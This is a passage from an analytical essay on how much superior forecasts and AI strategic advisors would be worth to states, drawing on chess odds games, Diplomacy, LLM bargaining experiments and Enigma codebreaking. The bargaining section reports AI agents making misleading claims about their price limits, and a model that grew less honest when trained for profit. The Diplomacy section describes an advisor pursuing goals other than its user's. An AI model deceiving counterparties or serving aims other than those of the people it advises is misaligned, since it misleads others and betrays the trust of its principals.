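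The model assumes both that prevention can work and how often it does. The headline figures come from a "neutral" scenario in which policies succeed in 5 per cent of cases. The pessimistic scenario uses 2 per cent and the optimistic one 10 per cent. In support, Mueller and colleagues found that large, unexpected improvements in a government's budget balance reduced conflict deaths by about 9 per cent, close to the effect the model produces in the optimistic scenario. But using grants to achieve such an improvement would cost about $10 per person in Chad and $100 in Libya, far more than $3. They reply that the grants would also bring other benefits.

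The results also depend heavily on economic losses. With the effect of conflict on growth left out, returns fell markedly, and in the pessimistic scenario prevention paid for itself in only four of the 12 stages. An earlier World Bank estimate, which did not account for the conflict trap in the same way, was a return of $16 per dollar spent.

None of these figures is a return to accuracy alone. Each divides the benefits of intervening by the cost of intervening, with the quality of the forecasts held fixed. Norland's fuel plan shows the difference:

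- Without a forecaster, buying protection every year would save 80 cents per dollar spent.
- With the 80 per cent forecaster, Norland spends $1.56 billion on protection and avoids $6.4 billion in losses, a return of about $4.10 per dollar.
- With the 90 per cent forecaster, the return is about $6.10 per dollar.

Good forecasts turn a losing investment into a profitable one, but the protection still comes from the tankers and storage, so a government that bought only the forecast would save nothing. The IMF estimates therefore show how much might depend on using forecasts well, but not how much Norland should pay for a better one.

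Campaigners have stretched the figures further. *Conflict Prevention is 100 Times Less Costly than Crisis Response* (Kraus and Iveson, 2025) bases its headline on the $103 estimate. That estimate applies to one group of countries, and its benefits include saved lives and output as well as lower spending on crisis response.

*If You Only Have a Hammer* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, comes closer to valuing the forecasts themselves. It estimates that using a forecast, compared with not using one, brings a gain of more than 60 per cent of GDP. This is presumably a total over many years, since the related IMF model adds up benefits into the indefinite future. The worked example suggests that moving from a good forecaster to an excellent one could be worth much less, except for rare events.

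Jason Matheny of RAND, a US research organisation, makes a bolder claim about accuracy. *Collaborative Intelligence* (Turan, Hickman and Barrett, 2024) quotes him as calling the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan "multi-trillion dollar decisions" and arguing that one more percentage point of forecasting accuracy would be worth tens of billions. That figure follows if an extra point of accuracy lowers the chance of a $2 trillion mistake by one point, because 1 per cent of $2 trillion is $20 billion. But forecasting accuracy and the chance of a mistake are different measures. If every sum in Norland's case were 20 times larger, so that a closure cost $2 trillion, one more point on the hit rate would be worth only about $1.4 billion, since most years bring no closure to predict.

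Matheny's argument also depends on leaders consulting the forecast, since a slightly better one is of no use to leaders who don't seek it. According to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), senior members of the George W. Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq and assumed that US forces could easily stabilise the country.

### What US agencies did with better forecasts

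The United States has run something close to a trial of this problem. In 2010 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, launched a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Five teams recruited thousands of volunteers, who answered about 100 questions a year on world events. The teams submitted forecasts every day, and an independent evaluator scored them.

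The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, reports that the team improved on the simple average of a comparison group's forecasts by about 70 per cent, more than the other four teams' improvements combined. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit training against common biases, teamwork, elite groups of superforecasters, and better algorithms for combining forecasts.

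Over roughly the same period, the intelligence agencies had a second source of better forecasts, a prediction market they ran on their classified network. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts there, which later proved more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports.

The intelligence agencies made almost no use of the prediction market or ACE's forecasts. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. One estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put ACE's forecasts into a finished report, although the agencies did circulate its training material. The National Intelligence Council ran the market for a while, then handed it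 back to IARPA, which did not consider running a permanent service part of its mission. The market's funding ended in 2020.

Sixty per cent of the interviewees blamed bureaucratic politics. Analysts had little to gain from using the forecasts and risked leaving a record of their errors. Fifty-six per cent mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest, and 48 per cent thought people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 per cent mentioned difficulty of use, and the same share mentioned a lack of transparency. Samotin and colleagues found most of their interviewees through earlier links with forecasting projects, so these answers may not represent the agencies as a whole. But people with such links had good reason to want the projects to succeed, which makes their account of the failure more credible.

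One interviewee argued that most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 per cent. In the cost-loss model, whether the difference matters depends on the threshold for the choice. Norland's fuel plan has a threshold of 10 per cent, so either number would justify it, and knowing which was right would not change the decision. For the naval operation, with a threshold of 30 per cent, the two numbers would lead to opposite decisions. How often real decisions fall close to their thresholds is an important unknown in estimating an advisor's value, and it cannot be determined from the interviews.

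Several interviewees thought that a senior official who demanded the forecasts would have solved much of the problem. Other governments use similar tools. An *Economist* article reposted on a Canadian military forum as *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'* describes Cosmic Bazaar, a platform on which British civil servants, diplomats and spies forecast events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The EUISS (2024), the European Union's security research institute, describes an early warning system that combines conflict forecasts with intelligence, visits to at-risk countries and political decisions about priorities. Neither source gives a measure of whether outcomes improved.

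In survey experiments with national security professionals, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that participants given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers worsened their overconfidence, particularly among the less accurate.

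That overconfidence leaves plenty of room for improvement. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* draws on more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they rated 90 per cent likely to be true were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they rated 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. The second error is more worrying for a government with a low threshold for action, since it would dismiss risks that justified action. These were quick answers to survey questions, mostly about current facts, so they measure intuition and not the work of an intelligence staff with weeks to prepare.

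Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. A state without an advanced AI could therefore close part of the gap at very little cost by training its officials better and routinely scoring their forecasts. The AI advisor would be worth only the gap that remains, which is smaller than a comparison with today's untrained officials would suggest.

### Absolute and relative gains

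A forecast that saves a government billions may still bring it little advantage over a rival. The savings are an absolute gain, because they leave the state better off than it would otherwise have been, but a relative gain must improve its position compared with the rival's. When Norland's forecaster predicts a civil war and Norland fills its fuel storage tanks, Norland saves money and Sudria loses nothing. Sudria may even benefit, because Norland, with fuel in reserve, keeps buying Sudrian exports.

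Norland could spend the savings on warships, so an absolute gain can become a relative one. The effect would probably be small, because if Norland's economy produces $2 trillion a year, the $4.84 billion that the 80 per cent forecaster saves is only about a quarter of 1 per cent of annual output. An advisor that saved as much on dozens of decisions every year would make a real difference over a decade, provided Sudria did not save as much too.

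Most of the gains in the IMF model are absolute rather than relative. Its data mainly cover conflicts within countries, and most of the benefits go to the people who would otherwise have lived through them. A government may still find it worthwhile to pay for prevention abroad. *Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model*, by Mueller, Rauh and Ruggieri, describes a forecasting and decision model developed for Britain's foreign ministry to help it choose which countries to assist and when. If prevention kept another country at peace, Britain might save on aid and emergency relief, but that alone would not be a gain at a rival's expense.

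The same forecast and the same $10 billion plan do produce a relative gain if Sudria itself plans to close the strait to force concessions from Norland. Norland's possible $100 billion loss is then Sudria's leverage, and the stored fuel removes it. The cost-loss model fits this case less well, because it treats the probability of the event as independent of the precautions. Salting one road does not make ice more likely on another, but Sudria can see the tankers arriving and choose a different threat.

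Many gains come only partly at another state's expense. In the tariff talks, the advisor's estimate of Sudria's true limit could bring Norland an extra $600 million a year. Sudria's treasury would lose revenue on each imported machine, but its carmakers would pay less for their tools. Norland would therefore gain more than Sudria lost, if Sudria lost anything overall.

One difference between the two kinds of forecast is how much value they would keep if Norland shared them. Norland could warn Sudria about the civil war and keep its full saving, unless the two countries then bid for the same tankers. But if it shared its estimate of the lowest tariff Sudria would accept, Sudria would know what Norland was holding out for, and the estimate would lose most of its value.

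## What better advice gains against an opponent in games and bargaining

An estimate of the lowest tariff Sudria would accept helps Norland only if Norland can use it against negotiators who want the opposite result. The cost-loss model leaves out such opponents. Researchers have measured the advantage that better skill and information give against an opponent in chess, the board game *Diplomacy* and simulated trade negotiations.

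### The limit in a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side wins, the other loses. The value of the game, v, is what a player gets on average when both sides play perfectly. Nobody can do better than v against a perfect opponent, so an advisor can then recover only what its own side was losing through mistakes. To get more than v, a player needs the opponent to make mistakes too. If a player currently gets u, and the best response to the opponent's mistakes would bring e more than v, then perfect advice adds:

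(v − u) + e

Suppose Norland and Sudria play rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round. As *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains, a player who picks each option at random with equal probability cannot be exploited, so v is zero. But Sudria plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, while Norland always plays scissors and so loses an average of 25 cents a round. An advisor who knew Sudria's habits would recommend paper, which wins an average of 25 cents a round. Half of the 50-cent improvement comes from correcting Norland's mistake and half from exploiting Sudria's.

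If Sudria chose at random, the advisor would not help Norland, however intelligent it was. Exploiting an opponent is also risky. If Norland always plays paper, it will lose every round once Sudria notices and switches to scissors.

### How much skill is worth in chess

The Elo rating system converts a difference in skill into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A player with a lead of d rating points expects to score:

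1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In chess, a player with a 400-point Elo lead has an expected score of about 0.91 per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The best programs, rated about 3,700, lead the best human by roughly 860 points, which gives them an expected score of 0.993. This figure is approximate because programs and people earn their ratings in separate pools.

Chess players start with equal pieces, but a state with a superhuman advisor might face a rival with a larger economy or army. Handicap games come closer to that situation. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, to play people after giving up a knight, a rook or even a queen. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these versions on his home computers, reports two blitz matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest fast-chess players, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with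 Leela*. Nakamura lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a slower contest, in which each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, although the program played at blitz speed. The opponents ranged from club players to an international master. Playing without one rook, the program won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports games with a larger handicap, where the program gave up its queen for a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 points to 14.

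| Program's handicap | Time limit | Opponents | Program's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | 88% |
| Rook | Blitz | Nakamura | 68% |
| Rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 75% |
| Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | Jerusalem field, average rating 2,166 | 71% |
| Queen for a knight | Blitz | Xiong | 41% |

Time to think helps the human a great deal. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that when its program starts without a rook, playing slow games instead of blitz is worth about 600 rating points to the human, and that a 2,400-rated international master would break even in slow games. With equal pieces, the Elo formula would give that master less than one point in a thousand games against a 3,700-rated program. An overwhelming lead in skill is therefore worth about one rook against a master who has time to think. Governments usually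 have weeks or months to consider a treaty, so slow games are the better guide to diplomacy, while blitz games may be closer to a crisis.

The program overcomes these handicaps by relying on human mistakes. An ordinary chess engine assumes the opponent will find the best reply, which is little help in choosing a move when every line loses against best play. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), the handicap versions do better by assuming an imperfect opponent. More calculation helps them only up to a point, after which their play starts to resemble an ordinary engine's and gets worse. A method that keeps the assumed opponent imperfect during longer calculation added about 150 rating points in online games against people.

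In the formula above, most of the program's success comes from e. In Jerusalem it kept positions so complicated that the humans eventually overlooked something. Nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by another engine, and some players lost with an accuracy above 90 per cent.

A strategic advisor would likewise need a good model of the particular government it faced, as well as a grasp of strategy in general. That model would be harder to build, because the handicap versions had played more than a million games by December 2025, while Sudria's cabinet may have negotiated a few dozen treaties.

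An advisor can help a great deal without choosing every move. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) simulated games between two players rated about 1,500, one of whom cheated by taking a few moves from a strong engine at well-chosen moments. The cheat's average score rose from about 0.51 to between 0.84 and 0.91, equivalent to a lead of roughly 290 to 400 rating points. The simulated players were engines, which are better than humans of the same rating at turning a good position into a win, so the paper treats its scores as an approximate upper limit for people. A minister who consulted an advisor on only a few decisions might still gain much of the benefit, if somebody could tell which decisions mattered.

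### Seeing further than the opponent

In their paper for OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues make an argument about traps that depends on how far ahead each side can plan. They define a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions over which a planner can reliably evaluate consequences, given realistic limits on time, computing power and information. A planner will fall into any trap whose harm appears only beyond that horizon.

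Norland might set a trap in the tariff talks by agreeing to 12 per cent on condition that Sudria never gives another country a lower rate without giving Norland the same. The promise appears harmless to Sudria, since everyone else pays 20 per cent. A year later, a larger neighbour demands a 4 per cent tariff in return for cheap gas. Sudria agrees, Norland claims the same rate, and Sudria is left with a lower tariff on Norland's machine tools than it would have accepted in the talks.

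To avoid this, Sudria's negotiators would have to foresee three decisions after the signing: the neighbour's demand, their own reply and Norland's claim. Norland would have to see equally far to know that the clause was worth asking for. Extending its horizon from one decision to two would therefore not help Norland here, and the whole benefit would come from seeing the third. Pruet and colleagues add that AI would make traps easier to produce, and that setting one is rational when success brings a large gain and failure only a moderate loss.

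Uncertainty makes the jump less abrupt. The rules of chess fix where each piece can go, but Norland must guess how the neighbour and Sudria will behave. If it predicts each of the three decisions correctly 60 per cent of the time, the plan works only 22 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent accuracy per decision, this rises to 73 per cent. If Norland would lose half as much from a failed trap as it would gain from a successful one, the trap is worth setting when its chance of success is above one in three, which requires accuracy of about 69 per cent per decision.

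Norland should still change its behaviour at a certain threshold, but the expected gain grows smoothly from there. How much this matters in practice depends on how deep typical diplomatic traps are and how predictable governments are, and Pruet and colleagues don't estimate either one.

### Advice to *Diplomacy* players

In *Diplomacy*, seven players control the European powers just before the First World War and compete for supply centres, the territories that count as points. They negotiate, write their moves in secret, then reveal them at the same time. Players need allies to make progress, but only one can win. Cicero, an AI that Meta released in 2022, plays the game and negotiates in ordinary English.

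Cicero wins at the game Diplomacy because of its moves rather than its negotiating. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero won nearly all of them, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players, who could reliably identify it as an AI.

The team also ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played one another with different abilities to communicate. Starting position affected the results more than communication did. Playing as France instead of Russia brought an average of 2.8 extra supply centres, while the best form of communication brought 0.2, which could be due to chance.

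In a second study, *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned Cicero into an advisor. They recruited 41 people for 12 games, which produced 1,070 player turns and 117 hours of play. Some of the players were experienced, while the novices had never played and did not know the rules. Each game had two to five human players, and Cicero won eight of the 12.

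On every turn, Gu and colleagues randomly assigned each player to one of four conditions: no advice, suggested moves, suggested messages to other players, or both. The advisor updated its suggestions whenever the player sent a message. Because the assignment was random, differences in results between the conditions should reflect the advice rather than the players' skill. They measured results by the supply centres a player gained or lost each turn, adjusting for the player's experience, the power they controlled and the stage of the game.

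Players did best with advice on both moves and messages, and slightly better than average with advice on moves alone. Advice on messages alone made their results worse. Novices who received both kinds performed about as well as veterans. In five games where novices had both, only one novice was eliminated, although three or four players usually are. In the other four games, the novices finished with more supply centres than they started with.

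The measured effects were modest. Having no advice lowered a player's result by about 0.05 supply centres a turn, which would come to roughly one supply centre over a three-hour game of about 18 ten-minute turns. Five games are too few to establish how often novices would survive.

The players rejected most of the advice. Novices accepted 32.6 per cent of suggested moves and 6.3 per cent of suggested messages, while veterans accepted 6.4 and 3.4 per cent. Gu and colleagues argue that advice can help even when players do not follow it, because it informs their own plans. Acceptance rates may therefore understate its influence. But much of the advice was not new to the novices, whose initial plans already matched 80 per cent of the individual moves that the advisor suggested.

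Suggested messages alone did harm, possibly because they served a plan that the player did not share. In one game, Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia, and the advisor suggested excuses to offer the Russian player. The person playing Italy ignored them, asked Turkey for help instead, and kept Warsaw. Gu and colleagues also found that the advisor sometimes recommended attacking a country the player wanted as an ally, and they suspect that it was pursuing the goals Cicero would have had. A government could face the same problem if its advisor assumed the wrong national aims.

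Cicero predates current language models, which may give better advice on what to say. The difference between novices and veterans is likely to remain relevant as models improve. The veterans had less to gain from advice and accepted little of it. A foreign ministry with experienced diplomats resembles them, so this experiment suggests that an advisor would help an inexperienced government most.

### When a stronger AI bargains with a weaker one

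Recent bargaining experiments mostly test AI agents that make the deals themselves, so they show what better bargaining is worth if people follow the advice completely. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings in December 2025, with a budget of $100 each. The agents first interviewed the employees, then negotiated without consulting them again.

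Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two versions, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Comparing sales of the same items across the four markets, Anthropic estimated that Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, or about 13 and 12 per cent of the average price of $20.05. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent, to the same buyer.

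People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

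The participants were volunteers from a company that sells both models, trading with colleagues. But a controlled experiment with larger sums points the same way. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had AI agents bargain over the quantity and price of goods in a supply chain, where the buyer knew whether demand was high or low and the seller did not. GPT-5.2 earned an average profit of $931 when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini earned $680. GPT-5.2 did better partly by holding out longer, for an average of 2.46 rounds compared with 2.03.

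Patience mattered more than capability, however. In bargaining theory, a discount factor of 0.9 means that a dollar agreed in the next round is worth 90 cents now. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties with known discount factors take turns to make offers, and the one who goes first receives this share:

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

δ₁ is the first party's discount factor and δ₂ is the other's. If δ₁ is 0.9 and δ₂ is 0.4, the first party gets 94 per cent, but if the values are swapped, it gets 16 per cent. Patience also increased the AI agents' shares, but by less. In the GPT experiments, the buyer's share was about 67 per cent when the buyer was the patient side and 26 per cent when the seller was, a difference of about 40 percentage points. Swapping the models between the buyer and seller roles changed the share by only 17 points.

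If this carries over to governments, better analysis cannot fully solve the problem facing Norland's minister, who is an impatient bargainer after promising exporters a deal by June. An advisor could recommend keeping the promise secret or never making it, but once Sudria knows about the deadline, it can wait.

The more capable model also did not always win when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to the flagships of OpenAI and Google. In a similar set of games, *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet was strong as a seller but weak as a buyer. A government that chose its advisor by general test scores might therefore get a poor negotiator.

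Capability had a clearer effect on mistakes. When each model in Liang and Xu's study bargained with a copy of itself, the weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the flagships never did. When flagships from different companies bargained with each other, three of 1,440 deals lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. Avoiding such contracts corresponds to the first part of the formula for zero-sum games, where advice helps by removing a player's own errors. Competent trade officials rarely sign a treaty that is worse than no treaty, so they would gain less from help in avoiding these errors than a weak AI model would.

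### When better information did not help

Two studies from May 2026 gave one side better information instead of a better model, and the advantage disappeared. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had two copies of the same model bargain over groceries such as rice and cooking oil. Each round, both sides named a price and sent a message. They traded at the midpoint if the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's. In some trials, one side knew the other's limit, meaning the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept, while the other side knew only a range.

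With each of the five models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the informed side captured less than half of the gains, and about a third on average, although theory predicts it would capture most of them. The uninformed agents opened with demands beyond the other side's true limit in about two-thirds of trials, while the informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more. The informed agents also made misleading claims about their own limits, but did not get a better price by doing so.

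If Norland bargained like these agents, its knowledge could leave it worse off. Suppose it learns that Sudria would go as low as 6 per cent. The range for a deal runs from 6 per cent to the current 20. If Norland captured a third of that range, it would settle at about 15 per cent, worse than the 12 per cent its officials expected to get without an advisor.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested a more complicated negotiation over a car, with ten terms including price, delivery date and warranty. Each agent cared about some terms more than others. In some trials, the researchers gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities, which should have let it trade the terms the other side valued most for the ones it wanted itself.

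The agents identified those priorities accurately and early in their written reasoning, but did not use them well. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one. The informed agents tended to give the other side what it wanted without asking for enough in return. Requiring them to write down, before each offer, what they would give and ask for did not make the final agreements more efficient.

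In both this study and the one by Ríos and colleagues, the final price depended heavily on the opening offer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation between opening offer and final price was 0.91. A rival without an advanced AI could exploit this by opening with an extreme demand.

These results are compatible with Project Deal, where a stronger model got better prices. In the May studies, the models were equally capable, and better information failed to help them. A strategic advisor that is good at producing facts and forecasts about a rival is therefore not necessarily good at recommending offers. A human diplomat given the same facts might use them better than the agents did, but neither May study tested that.

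The weakness may also result from how companies train their models. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profits in these negotiations, and it became better at bargaining but less honest. When they trained the buyer and the seller together, the result favoured the seller and reduced the total gains from trade. Further training might therefore turn a good forecaster into a good negotiator, but possibly one that uses dishonest methods a foreign ministry would not want to defend in public.

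### What carries over to states

Governments can leave a negotiation, which a chess player cannot do without losing. In the grocery experiments, both sides always had something to gain from a deal and got nothing without one, and they reached agreement in at least 97 per cent of trials. Sudria could keep its 20 per cent tariff and buy machine tools elsewhere. As long as it can do that and understands what it is signing, no advisor can get Norland a tariff below the lowest one Sudria would prefer to no deal. If that limit is 6 per cent, Norland can gain at most six percentage points over its officials' 12 per cent plan. It could gain more only by changing Sudria's alternatives, offering something else in return, or setting a trap that Sudria failed to see.

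Governments also bargain with each other repeatedly, so deception that wins an advantage now can lose them cooperation later. Suppose misleading Sudria would bring Norland $600 million a year for five years, but discovery would cost Norland $400 million a year in lost cooperation over the following ten. The deception would pay on average if the chance of discovery were below 75 per cent. Concern for its reputation therefore restrains a better-advised state only if its rivals are likely to discover the deception.

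Project Deal suggests that states with weaker advisors might not notice when they get worse deals, since people with the weaker agent were as satisfied as everyone else. A cabinet has more ways of noticing a bad deal than someone selling a bicycle does. Opposition parties and industry groups examine trade agreements for years and can compare the terms with those other countries received. But they may blame the minister for a poor result that the other side's advisor caused.

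A state without an advisor could also protect itself by keeping negotiations simple. The five people who beat the chess program at rook odds in Jerusalem won by steering complicated positions into endgames they knew how to win. In the games where the program gave up its queen for a knight, Leela Chess Zero reports that draws were fairly easy to get, because the program usually accepted a repetition of moves while it was far behind. Sudria could insist on negotiating a single tariff rate and reject any clause whose effects its officials could not work out.

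That defence has a drawback, because a complicated agreement can benefit both sides. In Liang and Xu's experiments, pairs of flagship models achieved 98.9 per cent of the total gains available, compared with 91.0 per cent for pairs of the weakest models. Norland's offer of a larger grain quota might be worth more to Sudria's farmers than the lower tariff would cost its treasury. If Sudria refused to discuss anything except the tariff, it would be harder to outwit, but its farmers would not get the larger quota.

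## What codebreaking and superior intelligence gained for states in the past

Chess programs and AI agents can play the same opponent hundreds of times, but a state fights each war only once. The closest historical parallel to a state having superhuman AI advisors that its rival lacks is a state secretly reading its rival's messages. The best-measured example is the Allied reading of German naval messages in the Second World War. German forces enciphered their radio traffic on Enigma, a machine that scrambled each letter according to settings operators changed daily. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park worked out many of those settings and called the resulting intelligence Ultra.

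### Enigma and the U-boats

German submarines, known as U-boats, hunted merchant ships carrying supplies across the Atlantic and often reported their positions by radio. Oehlen (2025), in *Enigma*, measured what the Allies gained by reading those reports. He digitised 43,272 decrypted U-boat messages from December 1942 to May 1945 and matched them with daily records of 676 U-boats. About 30 per cent of the messages gave a location, typically to within a square 11 kilometres across.

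Comparing shipping losses in months with and without decrypts would be misleading. Losses rose two- or threefold after Germany introduced a harder version of Enigma in February 1942, and fell after the codebreakers solved it that December. But the United States had entered the war only weeks before the change, which may explain much of the rise.

Oehlen's first check compares odd and even days, because German operators changed the machine's outer settings every day but its inner settings only on odd-numbered days. The codebreakers therefore had far fewer combinations to test on even days. They took 30 hours on average to find the settings, but about eight hours less on even days than on odd days. U-boats also hit 23 per cent fewer merchant ships on even days. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gap in the number of ships was about as large in periods when the Allies could not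 read the traffic. In those periods, though, the gap was only 6 per cent of the much higher losses and could easily have been chance.

The main test is an event study, which follows outcomes before and after an event. For each day, Oehlen compared the U-boats whose positions the Allies had decrypted with boats on patrol that had revealed no position that day or in the previous five days. He followed both groups from five days before that day to five days after. This removes the effect of anything constant about a boat, such as a skilled commander, and of anything that affected the whole fleet on a given day.

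The two groups had similar trends before the decrypt. For at least five days afterwards, sinkings by the located boats fell by 0.72 ships per 100 days on patrol, against an average of 0.89. They lost about 80 per cent of their effectiveness, probably because the Allies steered merchant ships around them. The located boats' own chance of survival was only 1.1 percentage points lower after five days, or about one extra U-boat sunk for every 90 positions. The results held when Oehlen adjusted for the located boats' tendency to be further west.

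He then estimated how many ships the decrypts had saved in two ways:

- **Rerouting.** The Allies learned positions on 7,443 boat-days. Multiplying by six days of reduced effectiveness and 0.0072 ships a day gives about 322 ships.
- **Sinking U-boats.** In a simulation without the added danger from decrypts, U-boats spent about 5,200 more days on patrol by the end of the war. At 0.019 ships a day, they would have sunk another 99.

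U-boats sank 601 merchant ships in this period, so the 421 ships saved were about 40 per cent of what the Allies would otherwise have lost. The rerouting figure may be too high, because it counts a full six days for every position even if the Allies located the same boat twice in a week. If positions were spread randomly over patrol days, removing the overlap would cut the total to about 350 ships, or 37 per cent of potential losses. Oehlen also compared German submarines with Italian and Japanese ones in the four months before and after December 1942, and found that sinkings by German submarines fell by about 32 per cent relative to the others.

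Replacing 421 ships would have cost about $16 billion in today's money, and Bletchley Park's wartime work cost at least $1.1 billion. Oehlen puts the ratio of benefits to costs at about 14.6. The cost figure includes Bletchley's work on every front but excludes American spending. The benefit figure excludes cargoes and the roughly 6,700 sailors' lives that Oehlen estimates the decrypts saved. The ratio is still closer than the IMF's estimates for conflict prevention to a return on information, because the merchant ships were sailing anyway and most of the saving required only a change of course.

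### Holding back to protect the source

Acting on intelligence can reveal its source. If the Allies had sunk every U-boat they located, Germany might have realised that they were reading its messages and changed its ciphers.

Oehlen models this problem as a two-period game. German commanders see the results at sea, which depend partly on luck, and pay for better ciphers if the results look suspicious. If the Allies are reading the traffic, they do best to hold back from acting on it in the first period so that they can keep reading it in the second. They should hold back most where Germany can best tell luck from foreknowledge. German headquarters knew where its U-boats were and how many it had lost, but knew much less about how many merchant ships were at sea. The Allies could therefore reroute ships freely but had to be more careful about attacking U-boats.

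The records fit this account. Decrypts lowered the five-day survival rate of U-boats with above-average commanders by about 1.9 percentage points, and made almost no difference to the others. The effect was larger in 1944–45, when the Allies had less time left to use the secret, and larger in American waters than in British ones, where Britain had more to lose if the source was lost. Oehlen acknowledges that a shortage of ships and aircraft could also have led the Allies to concentrate on the most dangerous commanders, and that better radar helped them later in the war.

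A simulation suggests that the Allies would have saved about 80 more ships if they had struck as effectively throughout as they did in 1944–45. They probably could not have carried out some of those strikes in 1943, so restraint may have lost them fewer ships than that.

The Allies also invented other explanations for their successes. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, described several in a Cambridge talk, *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993). British forces in the Mediterranean could not attack a supply ship they knew about from decrypts until an aircraft or submarine had sighted it and sent a signal for the enemy to overhear. Germany and Italy concluded that Britain had 400 submarines there, when it had 25. In the Atlantic, the British spread stories of a miraculous radar. German investigators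 reviewed Enigma's security several times and always decided that it was safe.

### How much Ultra shortened the war

Ultra's effect on the whole war is much harder to estimate. Hinsley (1992) argued in a lecture, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, that without Ultra the Allies would probably have had to postpone the invasion of Normandy from 1944 to 1946. In a later lecture of the same name in Cambridge, he said that Ultra had shortened the war by at least two years and probably four, though by the end of the talk his estimate was two, perhaps three, possibly four.

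Decrypts guided attacks on the supply ships of Erwin Rommel, the German commander in North Africa, and Hinsley argues that this kept Rommel out of Egypt in the summer of 1942. Losing Egypt would have delayed the Allied conquest of North Africa by at least a year. In the Atlantic, rerouting had already saved about 350 ships in the second half of 1941, in addition to Oehlen's 421, and decrypts later helped defeat the U-boats in 1943. Without the ships saved, the Allies could not have supplied an invasion in 1944. Ultra also helped them identify and locate the 58 German divisions in the west, with only two errors that mattered. An invasion in 1945 would have faced stronger coastal defences, new types of submarine and jet aircraft.

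Hinsley called counterfactual history "a difficult exercise, not to say a dubious one". He thought it reasonable to imagine the war without Ultra because the codebreakers had so nearly failed, but he did not try to say what everyone else would have done in the extra years. The Soviet Union might have defeated Germany alone. The United States had an atomic bomb by the summer of 1945, and Hinsley told a Cambridge audience he thought its use against Germany quite likely. His figure is therefore better evidence of how long the western Allies would have had to postpone their invasion than of how long Germany would have held out.

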